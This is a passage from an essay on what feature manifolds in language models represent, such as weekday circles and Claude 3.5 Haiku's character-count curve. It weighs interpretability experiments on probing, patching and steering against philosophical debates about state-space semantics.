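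Irregularities in the loop are a third possibility. The gaps between neighbouring days on the real loop are uneven, and an irregular loop usually can't be rotated or reflected onto itself. But real days are all 24 hours long, so the uneven gaps don't match anything in the calendar. They probably reflect how people use the words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. The vector for "May" was out of place among the months because "may" is also a verb. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss.

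Such irregularities are unlikely to be what makes May's point represent May, even though someone who knew English could use them to find May on an unlabelled circle. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, when the context made it clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The irregularity fades as the model gets better at identifying the intended meaning.

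### Three dimensions that fit the same loop

Even if we know which day goes with each point, we may not know which dimension the loop represents. Tuesday's point could represent Tuesday as a position in the week, the number 1 as the number of days since Monday, or "Wednesday" as the day-word likely to come next. In a text that lists the days in order, all three change together.

"Days since Monday" differs from position in the week only in having a starting point. To support the "days since Monday" interpretation, researchers would need to find that later layers treat Monday as zero, for instance by using the sizes of the numbers to determine which of two days comes earlier in the week.

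The next-word reading is easier to test, because a list of days can run backwards. After "Friday, Thursday, Wednesday", the next word is probably "Tuesday". If the activation at "Wednesday" is in its usual place, it represents the day just mentioned. If it has moved to where it usually is at "Monday", which "Tuesday" normally follows, it represents the next word. The questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used can't distinguish the two readings, because the answer to each question is also the next word.

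### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers argued about a more general version of this problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a network's activation space, and that nearby positions have similar meanings. Critics called this view state-space semantics. One of his examples was a space of faces, which he drew with three dimensions, although he thought the real space probably had at least twenty. Each dimension stands for some property of faces, such as the width of the nose, and each face has its own region.

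Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that a position can't have content unless the dimensions already do. If the nose-width dimension stood for the weight of the face's owner instead, faces close together in the space would no longer look alike. A dimension might stand for nose width because of its position in some further space, but then we have to explain what gives the dimensions of that space their content. It might instead stand for nose width because of a causal connection with noses, but then Fodor and Lepore ask why causal connections couldn't give every concept its content directly, as Fodor's atomism says they do.

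They also accuse Churchland of confusing neural spaces, whose axes are the activity levels of neurons, with semantic spaces, whose axes are properties such as nose width. Feature manifolds lie in neural spaces, so anyone who labels a manifold "position in the week" needs an argument for the label.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, had already replied to an earlier version of the objection by proposing to ignore the dimensions and compare only the distances between points. To test this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the measurements of light in different formats, such as decimals or binary digits, as if they were species with different senses. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of samples in each network's middle layer and correlated these distances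 across networks.

Networks with the same input format had correlations above 0.87 with one another. Correlations between networks with different formats were above 0.8 for three of the formats and lower for a fourth, which just numbered the samples. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten neurons in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another when they shared an input format.

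Laakso and Cottrell's measure is a good way to compare networks that have different neurons, but it doesn't show that distances give points their content. They designed it to ignore rotations and reflections, which are the only differences between the fourteen labellings of the week. On the idealised circle, every day's point has the same set of distances to the other six. They avoided this problem with colours by labelling each point with the sample that caused it, so causes determined which colour each point represented, as Fodor and Lepore said they would have to.

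Distances can't identify the dimension either. The seven letters for musical notes, A to G, also repeat in a fixed order, so a loop of notes could match the loop of days perfectly. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that a similar method, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with artificial networks, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

Texts mention all seven days so often that causal connections could settle every point on the weekday circle, so an atomist doesn't need to appeal to structure there. With structure, causal connections for two days would be enough. Once we know which points are Monday and Tuesday, only one of the fourteen labellings remains, and the distances settle the other five days. Structure seems more useful for values that are rare in the training texts. The point for an unusual temperature, for example, might get its content largely from lying between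 the points for two common temperatures, provided later layers treat it as an intermediate value.

### How word counts produce circles

A different challenge comes from research on why the circles exist. Karkada and colleagues derived them from how often words occur near each other. Word-embedding methods give each pair of words *i* and *j* a score of roughly

log (*P*ᵢⱼ / *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the two occur together and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what it would be by chance. The methods then choose vectors whose dot products match the scores as closely as possible.

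As a simplified example, suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.5 with its opposite. If each word gets only two numbers, the best choice is a square, with spring at (0.87, 0), summer at (0, 0.87), autumn at (−0.87, 0) and winter at (0, −0.87). The dot products are then 0.75, 0 and −0.75, which are as close to the scores as two dimensions allow. Any rotation or reflection of the square fits equally well.

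The key assumption is that the score for two words depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March score the same as June and August. Each row in a table of the months' scores is then the row above shifted by one place. The best coordinates for such a table are always sines and cosines. The largest pair usually completes one cycle a year, which puts the months on a circle. Smaller pairs that complete two or more cycles add ripples. For years, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open, bent curve. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B.

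They then changed the counts so that every pair of months occurred together only as often as chance would predict. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left "May" out when finding the circle). The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not.

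Seasonal words also help with the symmetry problem, because a labelling that rotated the months by half a year would put "December" near "beach". But this only relates words to other words. We would still have to explain what makes "ski" about skiing, which leads back to Fodor and Lepore's regress.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reaches a similar conclusion with a network that compresses a list of which words occur in a passage. The months form a circle in the network's vectors, but they already form one in the raw word counts. The network keeps the circle because it lets related words help reconstruct each other, as "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas". When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the vectors for the months moved towards right angles with each other and the circle disappeared.

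They contrast this with circles that a network needs for a calculation. They call a feature presence-coding if it represents whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and value-coding if it represents a number, such as an angle or a latitude. They trained a network to do arithmetic that wraps around, like adding hours on a clock, using data in which no pair of numbers appeared together more often than any other. The network's representations of the numbers still formed circles. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 94 per cent when they kept just the coordinates of those circles, but it fell to 3 per cent when they removed those coordinates and kept everything else.

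### Does the origin of the circle debunk its content?

The derivation doesn't use the calendar, and it would give a circle for any set of words with the same pattern of counts. This strengthens the suspicion that the circle is a by-product, and one could conclude from it that the weekday loop is about words and not about time.

The points may still have content about time. The counts have this pattern largely because people write about nearby dates together, since events close in time are often connected. The calendar is therefore part of the explanation of the circle. Similarly, the fact that a child learned the order of the months from songs wouldn't show that the child's thoughts are about songs. Karkada and colleagues' experiment with altered counts slightly supports the view that the points have content about time, since the circle seems to depend more on the time of year, which influences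 many words, than on how often the months themselves occur together.

It is hard to tell what the curve represents when word use and the calendar disagree, as with the kinks at the world wars. The kinks are distortions if the curve represents time, but accurate if it represents how people write about the years. To test this, researchers could ask a model how many years separate two dates on either side of a kink. If its errors matched the kink, the model would be using the curve as a slightly inaccurate measure of time.

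Bhalla and colleagues interpret the derivation as giving meaning to the distance between two points. The derivation shows that the distance carries information about how the words are used, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information.

### Testing rival shapes

Researchers often choose a shape by looking at a plot. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score how well different shapes fit the same activations. They wrote short texts in which three people do something at different times, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The correct completion is always one of the three names.

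For each shape, they worked out how far apart any two dates should be. On a circle, with the year running from 0 to 1, two dates that differ by δ should be 2 sin(π × min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart. They then searched for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that reproduced these distances, and tested it on activations they had set aside. The error, called stress, is

*S* = Σ(measured distance − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)²

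They tried seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally distant clusters. They mainly used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two or three billion parameters, but also tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion.

Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a logarithmic line, but the scores for different shapes were often very close. In a separate test on cities with Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next best shape scored 2.12, on a scale (−log *S*) where higher is better. Tiblias and colleagues had to resample their data 500 times to find a clear best fit for each of the time tasks. They suggest that there may not always be a single correct shape.

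The method also can't distinguish between labellings that fit equally well. If we moved every date forward by a month, the ideal distances on the circle and the stress would stay the same. The method would also be a weak test for weekdays, because if the seven clusters point in linearly independent directions, a linear projection can put their centres in any arrangement, including a circle, a line or a scrambled order. This is much harder with hundreds of dates, and when Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, the fit was consistently poor.

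*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) addresses the problem of close scores statistically. It compares circles, helices, tori and ribbons (helices whose radius changes steadily). A ribbon can always fit at least as well as a circle, because a circle is a special case of a ribbon, so the paper uses Bayesian evidence, which penalizes flexibility.

The most important result for the dimension view came when Tiblias and colleagues kept the sentences about dates but changed the question, ending some texts with a cue such as "The only person born in spring is". At the end of these texts, the activations formed clusters instead of a circle in all eight models tested.

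These models process text from left to right, so a later question can't affect the activation at the date, and the circle there remains. The question changes the activation at the last word, where the answer requires only the season. Dates in March and April are different determinates of position in the year, but they can share a cluster at the last word because both are in spring.

Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the activation at the date. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions they had identified made the model's answers worse, while noise in random sets of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs the information in the identified dimensions, but this doesn't show that it uses their circular arrangement, because the noise would make its answers worse either way.

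A model doesn't use a single dimension for dates. Within the same text, its activations can represent the day of the year at one word and the season at another. Anyone who labels a manifold therefore has to specify the layer and the position in the text that the label applies to.

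## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku: ten features or one curve

The best-studied feature manifold represents how many characters a line of text contains so far. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, start a new line whenever the next word would push the current line past a fixed width. A language model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks, but it receives tokens rather than letters, so its input doesn't directly give the length of a line. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks, from the first layers nearly to the last.

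In one of the paper's examples, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the text is about element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model should continue the line. The model therefore needs the count so far, the number of characters remaining, the length of the next word and the line width, which it has to infer from earlier lines.

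The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back, always between words, at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Four descriptions of the count

The first description uses latents, which the researchers call features. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, to train a dictionary of 10 million latents on Haiku. Ten of the latents respond to the character count. At the word "called" in the example, the latents for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 are both active. For most character counts, two latents are active, and latents for higher counts respond to wider ranges. Place cells in animals' brains divide up physical space in a similar way.

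The second description uses the activations directly, without a dictionary. The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The top six directions span a subspace that contains 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages.

The third description is the curve that the 150 averages form within this subspace. In the first three directions the curve looks roughly like a spiral staircase, and in the other three it twists in a more complicated way. An activation's nearest point on the curve gives the model's estimate of the count. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten latents alone, they got almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

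The fourth description is a set of 150 probes, one for each count, which together assign a probability to every count. Their root mean squared error was 5 characters.

### Why a good linear fit doesn't show a line

A single linear probe also predicted the count, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.985). If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about 5 characters, similar to that of the 150 probes. This accuracy does not by itself show that the model represents the count along a straight line.

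But the probe shows only that the count rises steadily along one direction. It doesn't measure variation at right angles to that direction, so the representation could still be curved. Similarly, you can work out how many steps of a spiral staircase you have climbed from your height alone, although the steps don't lie on a straight line.

Even if one direction is enough to read the count, the other five may give the model more room to keep the counts apart, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. If 150 counts were evenly spaced on a ray from the origin, the longest activation would be 150 times the length of the shortest. Language models also rescale activations before most calculations, which would remove much of the difference in length. A curve can keep the activations well apart while their lengths stay similar.

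The extra dimensions also make it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two activations by multiplying each by a matrix of weights and taking the dot product of the results. If the count and the width were each a single number, the head would multiply them, and the product would grow steadily with the count (42 × 50 = 2,100, 49 × 50 = 2,450), with no distinct change near the end of the line.

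On a circle of radius 1, by contrast, the dot product of points at angles α and β is cos(α − β), which is largest when the angles are equal. If the weights first rotate the count forward by the angle for five characters, the dot product is largest when exactly five characters remain.

The curve's ripples probably come from squeezing many points into few dimensions. Ideally, each count's activation would be similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others. That is easy in 150 dimensions, but in five or six the model can only approximate it. In a simplified version with five dimensions, where the points form a closed loop, the similarity between two points separated by an angle θ is

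(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity is 1 when the points coincide, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at about 104 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. It falls below zero and then recovers, a pattern that engineers call ringing. The researchers found ringing in Haiku's average activations, in the probes and in the latents' directions. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its nearest neighbours along the sequence and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

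So a slight similarity between the activations for two distant counts needn't mean that the model treats those counts as alike, and some of the curve's shape may not represent anything.

### From counting to breaking the line

Haiku computes the character count from the lengths of tokens. Early in a line, several attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break, and later they spread their attention over recent tokens. In effect, each head multiplies a number of tokens by about four characters and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

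A second curve, at the line-break tokens, represents the line width. An attention head that the researchers call a boundary head compares the character count with this width. Its weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

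One such head produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so it isn't enough on its own. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset. For example, one head's output varies most when 10 to 20 characters remain, and another's when 5 to 15 do. The sum of their outputs separates all the values in the relevant range and forms a new curve for characters remaining, which lies almost entirely in two dimensions.

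In its late layers, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token along nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary can therefore separate cases where the next token fits from cases where it doesn't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it had an AUC of 0.91. Given a random place where a line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku doesn't always predict the next token correctly.

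### Removing, replacing and disturbing the count

Several experiments show that the model uses this information. Erasing the six-dimensional count subspace in an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" example with other counts by subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for the new count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

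These results are good evidence that the subspace carries the count, but they don't show that the order of the points matters. If the model had stored 150 unrelated codes in the same six dimensions, erasing or swapping them could have had the same effects.

The researchers also looked for the equivalent of optical illusions. They noticed that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", a delimiter in programmers' change logs after which a line count might sensibly restart. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, where it means nothing, it disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the change. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive were mainly from computer code, such as ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the prediction more.

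The most natural explanation is that the model misrepresents the length of the line because it starts counting in the wrong place. In a further test that supports this, the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. "@@" led it to the wrong answer there too, except when the text after "@@" was longer than the other line. Philosophers often hold that something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong, and Haiku's representation of line length seems to be wrong here.

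### What the latents and the curve can each claim

Gurnee and colleagues call the two descriptions dual. Apart from small reconstruction errors, either the strengths of the ten latents or a position on the curve gives the model's count. On the unit-label view, the first latent in the example could be labeled "35 to 55 characters". That label is true, but it doesn't give the count of 42, which depends on how strongly both active latents respond.

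The researchers found that dictionaries of different sizes had count latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. They therefore call the division into ten latents "in some sense canonical", although a curve could be divided anywhere. They suspect that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the division. But they also found three latents for counts of about 20 to 45, one active at all line widths, one mainly at long widths and one mainly near the end of the line. Bhalla and colleagues are more sceptical about such divisions in general, and argue that different training runs can divide a manifold in different but equally valid ways.

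The strongest argument for the curve is that it makes the calculation simpler to describe. With ten latents for the count and, say, ten for the width, describing one boundary head takes 100 numbers, one for each pairing of a count latent with a width latent. Describing the same head with curves takes only a rotation and an offset. The researchers think the extra numbers are a "complexity tax" that comes from using latents.

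Simplicity alone doesn't establish what represents what, because a true description can be long. The researchers also first noticed the two curves by examining the latents, several of which were often active at once, at different strengths.

### One operation for every line width

The boundary heads are the best evidence so far that a network uses a dimension and not just a collection of values. If the counts and the widths each lie in about six dimensions, a 6-by-6 table of 36 numbers determines a head's score for all 22,500 pairs of a count and a width up to 150. The head then doesn't need to learn separately that 45 is close to 50, that 75 is close to 80, and so on, as it could in principle have done. But so few numbers can produce the right scores only if the points for the counts and widths are already suitably arranged.

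This supports the weak claim of the dimension view, that a point gets its content partly from its place in an ordered family. The head's response to the point for 42 depends on where that point lies relative to the points for the widths, and the head works the same way all along the curve. An atomist can still say that the point represents 42 because lines with 42 characters cause it, but would have to mention the order of the points to explain why the model breaks lines correctly.

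The comparison also meets the stricter standard for structural representation, which requires a relation between two vehicles to represent something too. The activations for the width and the count are both available, at different tokens. The relation between them reflects how many characters remain, and later layers use it.

There is less support for the strong claim that the whole curve represents the determinable "character count", because each comparison involves only one count and one width.

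In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) report more evidence for a general operation. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer read the target length and responded more strongly as the end approached. They also found aligned curves for current position and target length, with the same ringing as in Haiku.

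The heads also counted down when the model had to infer the length, as when a text listed several random strings of equal length. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of two earlier strings with activations from a text with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared these heads' activations for lengths in three kinds of text: instructions that give a number of words, random strings and DNA sequences. An activation for a given length in one kind was most similar to the activation for a proportional length in another, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. The heads therefore seem to use one scale for lengths in different units, so "distance to the end" may describe what they compute better than a label such as "number of characters" or "number of words". The researchers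 also found the heads active near the ends of tweets, haikus and table cells, though they picked these examples by hand.

### Counting in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the Haiku study on open-weight models. GPT-2 models predicted only 12.3 to 19.7 per cent of line breaks correctly, while Gemma-2 models predicted 71.1 to 78.1 per cent. Pythia-410m reached 63.8 per cent despite being smaller than the largest GPT-2. A linear probe also recovered the count less accurately from the GPT-2 model it was tested on (R² of at most 0.363) than from Gemma-2-9B (0.868). In most of the better models, the average activations formed a smooth, ordered curve, and three directions captured at least 93.9 per cent of the variance.

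In the models for which SAEs were available, T-Tech also found latents that respond to a limited range of counts, as in Haiku. The latents' automatic labels sounded plausible but often didn't mention position in the line.

One weakness is that every line in this experiment had the same maximum width of 150 characters. A line with 42 characters so far always had about 108 left, so a probe for one number would also work for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width.

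If the curve matters to the calculation, improving its shape should improve the model's behaviour. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, which misplaced line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small set of extra weights only to move the activations for each count closer to an ideal helix. This reduced the average error to 7.3 characters, even though the training never showed the model where lines should break. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters.

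They did something similar for questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which the original model answered correctly 36.3 per cent of the time. Training the activations towards ideal circles raised this to 73.3 per cent, while training them towards evenly spaced points on straight lines raised it to 60.5 per cent. When they assigned the numbers to positions on the circles at random, accuracy fell to 10.2 per cent. The order of the points evidently matters a great deal, and their shape somewhat less.

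But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original Llama model, the average error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The training must also have improved something outside the helix.

### Quantities without a clean curve

Other ordered quantities give less tidy results. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines four kinds of quantity in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B: a token's bracket depth, the indentation of a line of Python code, a cell's row and column in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction captured more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three directions, and rows needed between one and four. Order of magnitude needed four or five, and its averages were in no clear order, although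 linear probes could partly recover it (R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples). Among the 20 SAE latents that varied most with order of magnitude, none rose or fell steadily with it.

Bassi and Tomar classify the representations of brackets and columns as clean curves like the one in Haiku. However, the number of directions needed to capture most of the variance measures how much a curve bends, not whether there is a curve. Haiku's character-count curve needs six directions to capture 95 per cent of the variance, so points that lie mostly along one direction are closer to a straight line than to Haiku's curve.

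The result for brackets is weaker still. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for depth 0 pointed in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. One outlier and a cluster can produce a dominant direction even if the model has no graded representation of depth. Probes for depth were correct only 53 to 57 per cent of the time on new examples, compared with at least 99 per cent in training. Table columns are probably better evidence for a curve, since Gurnee and colleagues found rippled curves for both rows and columns in Haiku.

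The two researchers suggest that clean curves appear when a model can work out the quantity from the token itself. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this explanation, because it depends on every token since the last line break. Bracket depth also depends on earlier brackets.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much attention heads rearrange the averages. In Qwen3-4B, some heads rearranged the indentation levels strongly but kept them in order, much as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts. Other heads rearranged the orders of magnitude almost as strongly but scrambled them. So finding that a head transforms a set of points isn't enough to show that it operates on a dimension. Bassi and Tomar also didn't test the models' behaviour. When they replaced the three main directions for a quantity, probes for it became much less accurate, but this shows only where the information is.

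*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that digits, months and words for size each lie in order in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in separate subspaces, so there is also no sign of a general representation of order.

### Using the order without the curve

Even where a model represents a quantity on a curve, a calculation may use only one direction. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers' activations lay on a curved manifold, but changing them along a single direction was enough to change the model's answer. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers vary along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in the next two layers then compute which is larger, and twelve of them do much of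 this comparison.

This is consistent with the Haiku study, because the argument that one dimension is too few applies to attention heads, which compare activations by dot products. Qwen adds the two numbers' representations and its neurons compare them, so one direction for each number is enough. Haiku's last step is similar, since a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Haiku may therefore need curved representations to detect the end of a line but not to determine whether a word fits.

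Each of these directions in Qwen works like a variable unit, which fits the dimension view. But that makes the direction a better candidate than the curve for representing the dimension.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, show how one curve can serve two purposes. They trained a very small attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers up to 1,000. The model's representations of the numbers formed a curve. One direction mainly determined which number the model selected as the largest, and the remaining directions determined which number it then output.

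The researchers tested this by copying part of a larger number's activation into the activation of a smaller number in a sequence. When they copied only the main direction, the model still treated the original number as the maximum at 40 per cent of the positions where it should have moved on to a later one, but it almost never reported the larger number. When they copied everything except that direction, the model reported the larger number 92 per cent of the time and rarely changed how long it treated that position as the maximum.

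A linear probe could also read the numbers from this model with an R² of 0.981, close to the figure for Haiku. Yet the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction the model used to compare numbers.

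## Whether behaviour follows the curve when activations are moved along it

A researcher can make a network treat one value as another by replacing its activation, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts in Haiku. This shows that the network uses the separate points, but the replacement would also work if the values had unrelated codes. If the network uses the order of the whole dimension, moving an activation along the curve from Monday's point to Thursday's should take the output through Tuesday and Wednesday. The network should also respond correctly at the position of a value that the researchers left out when they fitted the curve, and its output should become disordered when the activation leaves the curve.

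### The circles of 2024

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles without looking for weekdays or months. They grouped the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. They then ranked the clusters by how hard each was to split into simpler features, and the weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The direction with the most variation usually corresponded to strength, which also set the distance from the centre, so the full shape is more like a cone than a ring.

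To test whether models use the circles, they were asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get right, so a network can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers found a plane in which the activations for the starting day lay near a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a question about the other day. They calculated the new position from the formula for a circle, so an evenly spaced circle is evidently close enough for the models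 to use.

They also tried points across the plane in Mistral, at 100 angles and at distances of up to twice the circle's radius from the centre. The answer depended on the angle, so a whole wedge of the plane acts as Tuesday. But a network that had learned a separate response to each of seven wedges would behave the same way, whatever order the wedges were in.

### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along curves in Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the weekday questions described earlier, they asked which month comes some months after another, which letter comes one or two places after another, and how old Bob is if he is some years older than Alice. There were 48 questions about letters and 909 about ages. The researchers took activations from layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer, and averaged them across questions with the same correct answer. They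 then drew a spline, a smooth curve, through these averages.

They built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to all the possible answers, with one extra entry for every other token. The distance between two such sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, was the Hellinger distance:

*d* = √(½ Σ(√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

The distance between two sets of output probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations matched them less well. This gap was largest for ages, probably because the activation curve bends so much that straight-line distance soon stops growing. For example, the straight-line distance between the activations for 30 and 50 may be about the same as that between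 the activations for 30 and 80.

Next, the researchers steered the model from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, a pattern they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

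The idealised weekday circle explains only part of this. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is close to the centre, so every day has weak support and other words can become more likely. But as in the earlier example of a meeting on Monday or Thursday, this point matches Tuesday and Wednesday best, so they would be the most likely days if the output depended on dot products. If the seven days lay at right angles to one another, the halfway point would have a dot product of 0.5 with Monday and Thursday and 0 with the rest, and the probability would jump directly from Monday to Thursday. The jumps therefore suggest that the real loop bends through more than two dimensions, or that the last layers respond nonlinearly.

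The researchers measured how unnatural the outputs were by adding up their distances from the output curve along each path. The total was about 2.8 times as large for straight paths as for curved ones.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line between two averages. The path they recovered resembled the activation curve more than the straight line did.

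| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total distance of outputs from the output curve: curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance of outputs from the output curve: straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
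| Match to the activation curve (*R*²): path recovered from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Match to the activation curve (*R*²): straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is useful because the search began on the straight line and used no information about the activation curve between its ends. However, the target outputs included "almost certainly Tuesday", and an activation near Tuesday's average is probably the easiest way to produce that. For months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty on activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints. Points in the middle of a straight line are often shorter than its ends, so the penalty could itself have pushed the path outwards. The weekday search had no such penalty and did about as well as those for months and letters.

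### Labels and order supplied by the researchers

The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the order in which the spline connects the points. Suppose they had used the same scrambled order of letters for both curves, and the gaps between successive points had still been roughly equal. The first and tenth letters in that order would be about nine gaps apart on both curves, so the correlation would again be close to 1. Comparing straight-line distances between activations with straight-line distances between outputs would avoid this problem, because it doesn't require a curve.

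For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues took the order from the activations themselves, by sorting the averages by their angle in the plane of the two main directions. Gupta and colleagues also checked their own weekday curves and found that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. The same check on letters and ages would show whether their order is also in the activations.

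The researchers' use of labels is less of a worry. They needed the correct answers to decide which activations to average, but Engels and colleagues had already found circles by clustering latents without using day or month labels.

Nobody seems to have steered along a curve that passes through the same averages in the wrong order. Such a curve would probably also give gradual transitions, for example from Monday to Friday to Wednesday, so gradual change alone is not evidence of order. The closest existing control is the experiment in which Todd and colleagues trained Llama towards circles with scrambled positions and its accuracy collapsed.

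### Smooth curves and blended neighbours

A spline will pass through any set of averages, and the outputs between two of them may be smooth only because the activation is a blend. On the idealised circle, the point halfway along the arc from Tuesday to Wednesday is only 0.10 radii from the midpoint of the straight line between them. A chain of straight lines from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday would therefore be hard to tell apart from the curve. If steering along this chain worked just as well, the success of curved steering would come from visiting neighbouring days in order, not from the shape of the path between them.

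Bhalla and colleagues used a path of this kind for continuous quantities such as temperature and colour, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They divided each range into five to ten bins and moved the activation in a straight line from each bin's average to the next. To test whether the curve matters, researchers would have to compare both kinds of path on the same quantity.

Blending is a particular concern at layer 28 because little processing remains after it. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire's account of the weekday experiment, argues that the result is striking because the shapes of activations and outputs "need not align at all". This is a fair point about early layers, but some alignment is expected near the output because nearby activations there tend to give similar probabilities.

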